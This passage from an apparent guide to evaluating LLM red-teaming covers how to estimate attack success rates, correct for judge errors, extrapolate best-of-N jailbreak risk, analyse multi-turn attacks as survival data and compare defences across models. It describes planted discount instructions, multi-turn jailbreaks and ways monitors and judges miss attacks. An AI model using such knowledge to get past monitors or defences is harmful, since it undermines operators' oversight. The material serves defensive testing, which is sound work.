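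The correction divides by the gap between the TPR and the FPR, so it becomes unstable when the two are close. With a gap of 90 points, a one-point error in the ASR moves the corrected rate by 1.1 points, but with a gap of 10 points, the same error moves it by 10 points. If the two rates are equal, the judge flags successful and failed attacks equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

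In practice the tester estimates the error rates from campaigns that people have labelled, and that adds uncertainty. For $n$ test campaigns, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

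For a strong defence, the middle term matters most. Suppose the true rate is 2%, the TPR 95% and the FPR 3%, so the expected ASR is 4.8%. With 100 labelled failures, uncertainty about the FPR alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.8 points, almost as large as the true rate. The corrected rate can easily be negative, in which case the data are compatible with a true rate of zero. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels, the tester should label about 15 failures for every success.

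Correcting a judge's verdicts with error rates measured on another target is riskier still. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge's true and false positive rates were 38 points apart for one model's answers and only 9 points apart for the other's.

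Fiedler got better results from a method that starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. When the judge is poor, the method relies almost entirely on the human labels, so it doesn't magnify the judge's errors. In biology, it found the right winner but overstated the lead, which it put at about 14 points. The same arithmetic applies to exam answers and attacks, as does Fiedler's advice to weaken the claim when the judge is poor.

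### When the attacks change, check the judge

A judge validated on last year's attacks may make different errors on this year's. Suppose the shop tests its monitor in January on haggling and in June on planted instructions:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, haggling | 10% | 95% | 2% | 11.3% |
| June, if the judge flags more failures | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23.0% |
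| June, if the judge misses more successes | 25% | 40% | 2% | 11.5% |

In the second row only the judge has got worse, though the monitor seems half as effective as before. Perhaps the bot now quotes the planted "40% off" while refusing it, and the judge mistakes the quotation for an offer. In the third row the monitor has got much worse, but the ASR hardly changes. Correcting with January's error rates gives 22.6% and 10.2%, both badly wrong. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of successful attacks changes, but only if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

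*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that those rates change. It compares four automatic judges' verdicts with human labels on replies to several attacks on four models. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the harmful requests were plain, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on replies from that model and 58% of the time on those from a larger one.

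These figures make the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right. In Wan and colleagues' unfiltered sample, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, and the best of them agreed with the hand labels fairly well. But 39 of the 48 successes were among the 112 replies on which the judges disagreed, so the ASR depends mostly on the replies that are hard to judge.

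Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that judges differ on where partial progress becomes success, so requiring them all to agree gives a stricter count but not necessarily a more accurate one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

Conversation length can also affect how accurately a model judges an attack. In *ObjexMT* (2025), models tried to work out the hidden aim of multi-turn jailbreaks. They were 15 to 20 points less accurate on conversations of five or six turns than on those of one or two, but just as confident. Accuracy recovered in longer conversations, where attackers often restated their goal. Judging is easier when the judge is told the goal, but testers who compare short attacks with long ones should still check the judge on both.

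### Labelling a sample by hand

Testers need human labels for each attack family against each target, with and without the defence. The defence needs its own sample because it can change how replies read, for example by replacing clear refusals with vague or broken text. In a small test, people can label every campaign. In a large one, the tester can draw random samples from the campaigns that the judge called successes and from those it called failures. If people confirm a share $u$ of the first group and find that a share $v$ of the second group actually succeeded, then

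$$a = \mathrm{ASR} \cdot u + (1-\mathrm{ASR}) \cdot v.$$

In the second row of the shop's table, people would confirm about 41% of the judge's successes and find that about 0.6% of its failures were really successes, which gives $0.23 \times 0.41 + 0.77 \times 0.006 \approx 10\%$. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its ASRs with the first term only, because nobody labelled the replies judged harmless. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest ASR to last place. However, this correction would make an attack look weaker than it is if the judge often misses its successes.

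The labellers should see the goal, the written criterion and the whole campaign, but not the judge's verdict or which defence was in use. Labellers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates calculated from faulty labels measure how often the judge agrees with the labellers, not how often it is right. Having two people label part of the sample shows how much they disagree, though both may miss the same errors. Wan and colleagues' annotator, for instance, could tell whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false, so experts should label campaigns whose goals require specialist knowledge.

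Some campaigns will have no verdict. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the judge model did not score 34 of 800 replies because of its safety training. People labelled 14 of these as refusals, three as compliance and 17 as unclear. Dropping such cases could remove the most harmful replies, and counting them as failed attacks would make the defence look better than it is.

The judge that produces the final ASR should also be different from the one that guides the attacker, because a search that maximises a judge's score will find responses the judge wrongly counts as successes, as well as real failures of the target. If the tester replaces the judge between January and June, the new judge should rescore January's saved conversations, and the tester should check its scores against the human labels for those conversations before comparing the two months.

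## Repeated attempts, conversation length and statistical uncertainty

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many times the attacker can try. A customer who gets no discount on Monday can open a new chat on Tuesday, so a test with one attempt per goal doesn't show whether an attacker would succeed within a hundred. An ASR is also an estimate from a limited number of campaigns, so testers need to know how far it could be from the true rate.

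### Success within K attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Two bots can each let through 1% of single attempts but perform very differently under repeated attempts. If the first has the same 1% weakness on every goal, an attacker who makes 100 attempts per goal will succeed on $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of goals. If the second always fails on one goal in a hundred, perhaps because of a mistake in its price list, and never on the rest, the share stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish the two. For a given average success rate $p$, uneven difficulty can only lower the share of goals the attacker achieves, so $1-(1-p)^n$ is an upper limit on that share after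 $n$ attempts per goal.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a real case of the same kind in *Depth, Not Breadth*. On one target, Gemma-2-9B, a defence called SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate filter stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, attacks had succeeded on 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against the filter. This difference is too small to rank the two defences, but SAGE no longer had the large lead it had on single attempts.

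Testers should therefore attempt each goal many times and keep the results. If $k$ of $M$ stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random $N$ of them include a success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

If 4 of 100 attempts at a goal succeed, a random selection of ten of those attempts will include at least one success about 35% of the time. Averaging this probability over goals gives the ASR for a budget of ten attempts. The same calculation works for every budget up to $M$, without any assumption about how difficulty varies.

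The attempts must differ, though. Zhang and colleagues found that in part of their experiment they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a target with its randomness turned off. Each reply looked normal, but the 100 attempts were effectively one attempt repeated, with small differences caused by the serving software. They turned the randomness back on, and they recommend checking for this problem by dividing the number of distinct replies for each goal by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, unless a filter is returning the same stock refusal each time.

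### Predicting larger budgets

A tester who can afford 100 attempts per goal may want to know what 1,000 would do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each goal its own success probability $\theta$ and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density is

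$$\frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A goal survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Multiplying the density by this term just adds $N$ to the exponent of $(1-\theta)$, so the average over all goals is $B(\alpha,\beta+N)/B(\alpha,\beta)$, and

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

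The table applies this to four bots, all with an ASR of 1% on a single attempt:

| How difficulty varies between goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal at 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=99$ | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=9.9$ | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of goals always fall, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

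For large $N$, the share of goals that survive shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Ten times as many attempts therefore divide that share by about $10^{\alpha}$, and a small $\alpha$ means slow growth in the ASR. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 harmful goals with three attacks, two targets and two judges. They estimated $\alpha$ from $n=100$ attempts per goal, then started from the ASR they had measured at that point and projected it forward:

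$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If attacks had succeeded on 80% of goals after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts would be $1-0.2\times\sqrt{0.1}\approx 94\%$. Across the 12 combinations, the predictions for 1,000 attempts differed from the measured ASR by 1.7 percentage points on average and by 6 at most. A simpler method, which put each goal's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$, was off by 12 points on average. It underestimated the risk because it assigned zero probability of success to every goal with no success in 100 attempts.

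The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters did worse on the first attempt than one that adds a generated string, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per goal, the letter-changing attack had succeeded on 93% of goals and the other on 75%, according to one of the judges.

### When extrapolation is unsafe

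Zhang and colleagues tried to extend their SAGE results beyond 100 attempts with a variant of the same model, but the variant failed. Because the attacker never achieved many of the goals, they added a separate group of goals with a success probability of exactly zero. At 100 attempts, the budget used for fitting, the variant estimated ASRs of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% on three targets, compared with measured ASRs of 67%, 22% and 15%. For the first target, it predicted 64.5% at 1,000 attempts, below the 67% measured at 100. Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusions about larger budgets.

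They explain the failure by saying that attacks achieved some goals on nearly every attempt and others only rarely, which a single Beta curve fits badly. That explanation can't be right for the third target, where 22 successes were spread over 15 goals, so no goal can have been achieved more than eight times in 100 attempts. The fitting method may have contributed, since they matched summary statistics while Feng and colleagues chose the parameters that made the full data most probable. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the original method, but a good reason to check any fit.

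A tester can first check whether the fitted curve reproduces the ASRs already measured, then fit the model to the first 20 attempts per goal and see whether it predicts the result at 100. A projection that passes both checks can still be wrong if the attacker learns between attempts, because $p$ then rises during the campaign. In Jain and colleagues' test, attackers succeeded only when they could see their earlier attempts. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also apply only to one attack, target, judge and set of goals, so they can't be used for a new attack family.

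### Judge errors add up too

As Nguyen and colleagues' example showed, a small error rate per reply becomes a large one per goal when the judge scores many replies. If the judge wrongly calls a failed attempt a success with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it credits the attacker with a goal after $K$ failed attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

With $f=1\%$ and $K=100$, this is 63%. A perfect defence would then look the same as the first bot, which has a real 1% weakness on every goal. To keep false successes below 1% of goals over 100 attempts, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 failed replies.

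In *Depth, Not Breadth*, two judges scored the same 10,000 replies from a defended Gemma-2-9B. One flagged 1.9% of replies as harmful and the other flagged 18.2%. The attacker succeeded on 41 of 100 goals according to the first judge and on 99 according to the second. The second judge often flagged replies for repeating a harmful request, even when they didn't help with it. Such errors cluster on certain goals, so they add up more slowly than the formula suggests, but 100 attempts per goal still left many chances for them. When the ASR is low, it may be easier to have people check flagged replies than to correct the ASR with a formula. For each goal the judge counts as lost, they would check flagged replies until they found one that was harmful or had checked them all.

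False alarms also accumulate as conversations get longer. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless turns would stop about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations if its errors were independent. The false alarm rate per turn is therefore a poor measure of how many customers the monitor will interrupt.

### Turns as time to failure

An ASR at ten turns hides whether the attacks succeeded at turn two or turn nine. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, keeps this information. Let $T$ be the turn at which an attack first succeeds. The hazard at turn $t$ is the chance of success at that turn among conversations that have held out so far,

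$$h(t)=\Pr(T=t \mid T\ge t),$$

and the share of conversations that survive beyond turn $t$ is the product of the chances of surviving each turn, $S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1-h(u)\big)$.

Some conversations end before anyone sees whether the attack would have worked. Statisticians call these censored. Suppose the kitchenware shop runs five attacks with a limit of ten turns. Three succeed, at turns 3, 6 and 8. One reaches turn 10 without success. The last stops after turn 4 because the connection drops. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the hazard at each turn from the conversations still running at that point:

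| Turn | Still running | Successes | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | $4/5 = 80\%$ |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | $80\% \times 2/3 \approx 53\%$ |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | $53\% \times 1/2 \approx 27\%$ |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of ASR by turn 10 is 73%. It uses the four turns of the dropped conversation that the shop observed. Counting that conversation as a failed attack would give $3/5=60\%$, and leaving it out would give $3/4=75\%$.

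The method assumes that censored conversations would have led to successful attacks at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable when a connection drops, but not when an attacker model refuses to continue with the most harmful goals. It is plainly wrong when the monitor ends the conversation. If the monitor had stopped the fifth attack at turn 4, with no restart allowed, the attack would have failed and the right ASR would be 60%. Treating that conversation as censored would instead estimate how often attacks would succeed if the monitor never intervened, which would leave out much of the benefit the shop wants to measure.

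### Two studies of time to failure

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to multi-turn attacks on agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and web search. An attacker model tried up to ten strategies for each harmful task, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. The paper measures time in strategies rather than turns, so its curves show how many strategies an attacker needs to succeed.

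To summarise each curve, they add up the share of tasks that have fallen by each strategy:

$$\mathrm{RMJD}=\sum_{s=1}^{10}\Pr(\text{success by strategy } s).$$

Restricted mean jailbreak discovery is higher when attacks succeed earlier or more often. If the first strategy succeeds on half of all tasks and no strategy succeeds on the rest, the score is 5. If that same half takes until the tenth strategy, the score is 0.5, although the final ASR is 50% in both cases. By this measure, Qwen3-Next was the easiest of five models to misuse, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most resistant.

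Talokar and colleagues also estimated how the attack language changes the hazard, comparing each language with English on the same tasks. The 95% interval for the hazard relative to English was 1.18 to 2.08 times for Urdu attacks on Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.44 to 0.74 times for Telugu attacks on Qwen3-Next. The lower hazard in Telugu is not clear evidence of better safety, because the transcripts suggest that it arose largely from the model's poor use of tools in that language. They made 18 such comparisons and found a clear difference in five, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

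*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), an earlier study, also measured time in turns, but the failure it recorded was a model's first wrong answer after a correct one. It asked nine models exam-style questions, kept the conversations that started with a correct answer, and then pushed back for up to eight rounds with stock messages such as "Are you sure?". The data cover 36,951 turns. Sudden changes of meaning from one message to the next were associated with a higher hazard, up to 4.6 times higher for one model. This effect changed over the course of a conversation, so a single hazard ratio would summarise it poorly.

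Li and colleagues' finding on gradual change is harder to use. They call cumulative drift, the running total of these changes, protective because it was associated with a lower hazard in their regression. Yet the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 or more. The user's side consisted of eight stock messages, so the measured drift may partly reflect which messages came first. Giving in on an exam question also differs from giving harmful help, so the result is not good evidence that gradual attacks are safe.

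### Fast detection can hide missed attacks

Developers of monitors often report the mean number of turns to detection. In the DeepContext evaluation, Albrethsen and colleagues report a mean of 3.12 turns for Qwen3Guard, which caught 36% of the attacks, and 4.24 for their own monitor, which caught 83%. The mean appears to cover only the attacks that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches blatant attacks early and misses all the others would score very well. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute Qwen3Guard's low mean to its poor detection rate.

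A fairer average includes the missed attacks. If each missed attack counts as seven turns, the median attack length in that test, the average becomes $0.36\times3.12+0.64\times7\approx5.6$ for Qwen3Guard and $0.83\times4.24+0.17\times7\approx4.7$ for DeepContext, so DeepContext now has the lower average. Seven turns is only a rough substitute for the real lengths. A better report would show the share of all attacks caught by the end of each turn, and how many of those were caught before the first harmful reply.

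### Zero successes and correlated trials

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent campaigns and none succeeds. The true ASR could still be above zero. If it were $p$, a clean result would have probability $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%.$$

A quick approximation is $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

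The calculation is too optimistic if the campaigns are related. If the 300 campaigns consist of three for each of 100 goals, a defence that blocks the first campaign for a goal will probably block the other two, so those two add less information. For $m$ campaigns per goal with correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the usual adjustment divides the total number of campaigns by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. With three campaigns per goal and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+2\times0.5=2$, so the 300 campaigns give about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound doubles to about 2%.

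This is an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that exact intervals require a real count of independent trials, not an effective sample size, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each goal its own success rate drawn from a Beta distribution, gives a bound of about 1.6% here. But a clean result contains no information about the correlation, so the tester has to estimate it from other data, such as the run without the defence, or assume a cautious value.

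The unit being counted also has to match the claim. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply worse than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The 4 is a count of prompts, but Anthropic collected five replies to each, so the share of harmful replies, which is closer to what users experience, can't be worked out from the published figures.

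Comparing two defences takes far more trials than setting an upper limit on one defence's ASR. By Kaur's calculation, 299 trials without a successful attack are enough to rule out an ASR of 1% or higher at the 95% level. Showing that a new defence has cut the ASR from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 trials for each defence, if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

### Uncertainty from goals, families and runs

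When some attacks succeed, the tester can estimate an interval with a form of the bootstrap that resamples goals. A computer draws 100 goals at random from the 100 tested, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the attempts at each goal together, calculates the ASR, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two defences, the computer should draw the same goals for both and calculate the difference in ASR each time.

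Resampling attempts within each goal, as well as the goals themselves, can badly bias intervals for success within $K$ attempts. Zhang and colleagues did this with their 100 attempts per goal, then tested the method on simulated data. Its 95% intervals contained the true ASR only 4% of the time. A goal with one success can lose it when attempts are resampled, but a goal with none can never gain one, so the intervals are too low. Resampling goals alone avoids this bias, because each goal's result already reflects the chance variation in its own attempts. If no attempt succeeded on any goal, the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%, and the tester should use the exact bound instead.

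Testing only a few attack families adds uncertainty that running more campaigns can't remove. In the shop's hold-out test, the ASRs for the four families ranged from 2% to 36% and averaged about 13%. Even if each ASR were exact, the average would have a standard error of about 8 points if we treat the families as a random sample of possible ones. With only four families, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 38%. Families in a test are not really a random sample, so this interval is only a rough guide. The separate ASRs are more useful than an average over thousands of campaigns, which would look more precise than it is.

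Results also vary between runs of the same test. When Zhang and colleagues repeated four of their SAGE experiments with a new random seed, the success rate per attempt changed by at most 0.32 points. The number of goals the attacker achieved at least once within 100 attempts barely changed on three targets, but fell from 15 to 8 on Gemma-2-9B. The attacker had succeeded only about 20 times in 10,000 attempts on that model, so the number of different goals achieved depended largely on chance. Three of the four repeats, including Gemma's, also ran on different hardware. This measure is therefore noisiest for strong defences. Testers should repeat the whole procedure several times, including the attacker's search and, if they train the defence, its training.

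### How much a clean result proves

Kaur treats a clean result as evidence between two hypotheses. Suppose the shop's bot either gives way in 1% of trials or in 0.5%. A run of 520 trials without a success has a probability of about 0.5% under the first hypothesis and 7.4% under the second, so it makes the safer one about 14 times more likely relative to the other. Now suppose the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%. The probabilities are 59% and 77%, and the same clean run hardly changes anything. The rarer the failure, the less its absence proves:

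| ASR of concern | Clean trials to rule it out at the 95% level | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

Kaur examined eight public test sets. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Even 100,000 trials without a failure could not double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis if the failure rate of concern were below about 1 in 72,000. Public tests can therefore support claims about common failures, such as unauthorised discounts, much better than claims about rare catastrophic ones.

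Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is easy to misread. At a suspected attack success rate of 1%, about five successes would be expected in 520 trials. Seeing only one therefore also favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than seeing none would. That one success still means somebody has found a working attack.

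Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence in far fewer trials. If an attacker breaks weak defences in 90% of campaigns and sound ones in 10%, a single failed campaign is nine times as likely with a sound defence. In Kaur's calculation, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts provide at the 0.1% rate. An attacker who breaks 90% of weak defences and 85% of sound ones is more successful overall, but five failed campaigns by this attacker would provide less evidence than one by the first. The tester can estimate an attacker's success rate against weak defences by running the attacker against a system known to be weak. The rate against sound defences is harder to estimate because it requires a system known to be sound.

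Each adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the previous reply. An independent repeat means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. If three such campaigns all fail, counting each message as a trial would give 300 failures instead of three, and would lower the upper bound on the attack success rate from 63% to 1%.

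All these bounds apply only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Kaur points out that a defence can go through a long test without a successful attack and still have an ASR close to 100% in service, if its weakness lies entirely in attacks that the test almost never draws and real attackers nearly always use.

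## Getting results that do not depend on one model

An attack success rate (ASR) describes one model under one set of attacks, and both change quickly. If a defence cut the ASR to 5% on last year's model, a developer needs to know whether it would do the same on this year's.

### Why scores go out of date

Hosted models can change while keeping the same name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) from ten providers every hour for over four months. Each request contained the single letter "x", and the researchers recorded the log probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest next tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ on two successive days, and $n$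 different tokens appeared, the size of the change is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

The researchers flagged a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a one in five chance of changing within three months.

The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a specific change, so nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes affected safety. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. An open-weight model is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the tester keeps a copy and runs it.

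A product can change even when its underlying model does not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in the company's coding tools. One was a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. An automated test that ran each campaign without a break would not have triggered the bug, even though an attacker who paused for an hour would have.

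Even a date in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same. In May 2025, developers in a Google forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, reported that requests for the 25 March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro were going to a 6 May version without notice. Google's documentation allowed preview models to change. The makers of the coding tool Aider (2025) had published a wrong cost for running their benchmark on the March version, and could not rerun it because that version was no longer available.

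Companies also withdraw models openly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the company's API on 30 November 2026. Talokar and colleagues had found it one of the two most resistant of five models, and nobody can now repeat that measurement through the API. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which will make many of the results in *MT-JailBench* and *MultiBreak* impossible to repeat too. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. Its October 2026 API version also removed the settings that control how randomly a model picks words, so tests that relied on them can't run unchanged on that version.

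Published prompts become less useful as tests as developers train on them. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and an F1 of 0 on 200 unseen prompts, where it caught none of the harmful ones. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ProtectAI v2 is a prompt-injection detector and the unseen prompts are plain requests. The guardrails in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* also did worse on new prompts, but memorisation may not be the only cause there either.

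A new attacker model can raise the ASR even when the target and the defence stay the same. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that, for a fixed set of targets, ASR rises roughly linearly with the attacker's score on a general knowledge test. An attacker's size is a poor guide to its strength. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), eight attacker models had ASRs between 2.5% and 10.3% against the same Llama-3.1-8B target, and the most successful was one of the smallest. That experiment tested whether answers were faithful, not whether they were harmful, but the problem for testers is the same. Testers who upgrade the attacker should also run the old one, or they won't know whether the defence has got worse.

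### Mechanism claims and deployment claims

Testers use ASRs to support two kinds of claim. A mechanism claim is that a type of defence makes attacks succeed less often, for example that rewriting a customer's message before the bot reads it makes disguised requests fail more often. A deployment claim is that one complete system is safe enough to use today. The kitchenware shop needs to establish a deployment claim before it opens its bot to customers, and evidence for a mechanism claim is not enough to do that, however strong it is.

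Results depend on the exact system tested, because small choices have large effects. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) gave one small open model 100 different system prompts and found that its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report on 15 closed models, found that the multi-turn ASR of Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and they warn that the ranking could shift with new runs or model updates.

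A deployment claim should therefore specify the model version, system prompt, settings, monitor and threshold, and have an expiry date. If the shop's bot runs on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's standard service, the claim can't extend past 14 January 2027, and it should expire sooner if any part of the system changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a model update until it meets the deploying company's own safety and performance standards.

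A gate can't block updates that the provider makes silently. To catch them, the shop could run Chauvin and colleagues' check every hour, which would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and repeat a small set of attacks whenever the check raised an alarm. The check needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on one large gateway returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test for a user who can't see inside the model, and weighs missed changes and false alarms against cost.

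### Testing one defence on several targets

To test a mechanism claim, the tester runs the same campaigns with and without the defence on each target. A live attacker's messages will differ between runs, so the tester keeps the goals, attacker, budget and judge the same. On hosted targets, the tester should alternate defended and undefended campaigns so that if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change affects both groups about equally.

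Pairing the campaigns also shows whether the defence creates new weaknesses. Suppose attacks succeed on 120 of 200 goals without a defence and on 30 with it. The defence may have stopped 90 attacks and enabled none, or it may have stopped 95 and enabled five that had failed without it. The totals are the same in both cases, so the tester should record the outcome for each goal.

The targets should include open-weight models from several families. The tester should freeze the weights and the software that runs them, so that the experiment can be rerun in two years with a new defence or a new attacker. The tester also needs several attacks, because an attack that fails on the undefended target can't show that a defence helps. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) ran 19 single-message attacks on six models. One attack succeeded on 2% of goals against Llama 2 and 100% against Llama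 3, while another fell from 97% to 30% between the same two models.

It helps to include a defence that does almost nothing, as *ACEA* (2026), a platform for matches between attackers and defences, does. If attacks succeed against that defence but never against the others, the zero success rates probably aren't due to a broken judge. The same experiment also shows the need to record which model each defence uses, because *ACEA* had to infer this for four defences from the timing of requests in a log.

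The effect of a defence is the difference between the two ASRs on the same target. *D-Judge* (2026) is a defence that rewrites the target's replies, while keeping their meaning, to disrupt multi-turn attacks. These are its results against one attack method, X-Teaming:

| Target | No defence | With D-Judge | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 2.6% | 8.4 | 76% |
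| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.4% | 7.6% | 52.8 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.1% | 25.2% | 45.9 | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.6% | 20.1% | 68.5 | 77% |

Comparing results between targets would be misleading here, because GPT-5.4 without the defence did better than Llama with it. Within each target, the defence stopped between two thirds and seven eighths of the attacks that would have succeeded. The reduction in percentage points was much smaller on GPT-5.4 because its ASR was already lower without the defence. Testers should report both the point reduction, which shows how many attacks the defence stopped, and the relative reduction, which is easier to compare across targets with different starting ASRs. An average over four targets is about as uncertain as one over four attack families, so the results for each target matter more than the average.

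The developers should also hold out at least one target model, just as they hold out an attack family. The held-out model should behave differently from all the development targets. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, for example, may share so much training that a defence tuned on the first would face an easy test on the second. Choosing a model from a different company does not ensure that it behaves differently.

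### Paraphrasing on two models

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a November 2026 study, tested five attack families on seven open-weight models. They then ran four defences on two of the models, using ten disguised requests and ten role-play prompts:

| Defence | ASR, Mistral-7B | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
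| Keyword blacklist | 35% | 25% |
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |

Paraphrasing looked excellent on Llama but too weak on Mistral to be worth keeping, so testing it on only one model would have been misleading. The other three defences performed about the same on both models.

Chance could easily explain the rise on Mistral from 10 to 12 successes. The contrast between the models is harder to explain that way, because the two effects differ by 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 20 if the prompts are independent.

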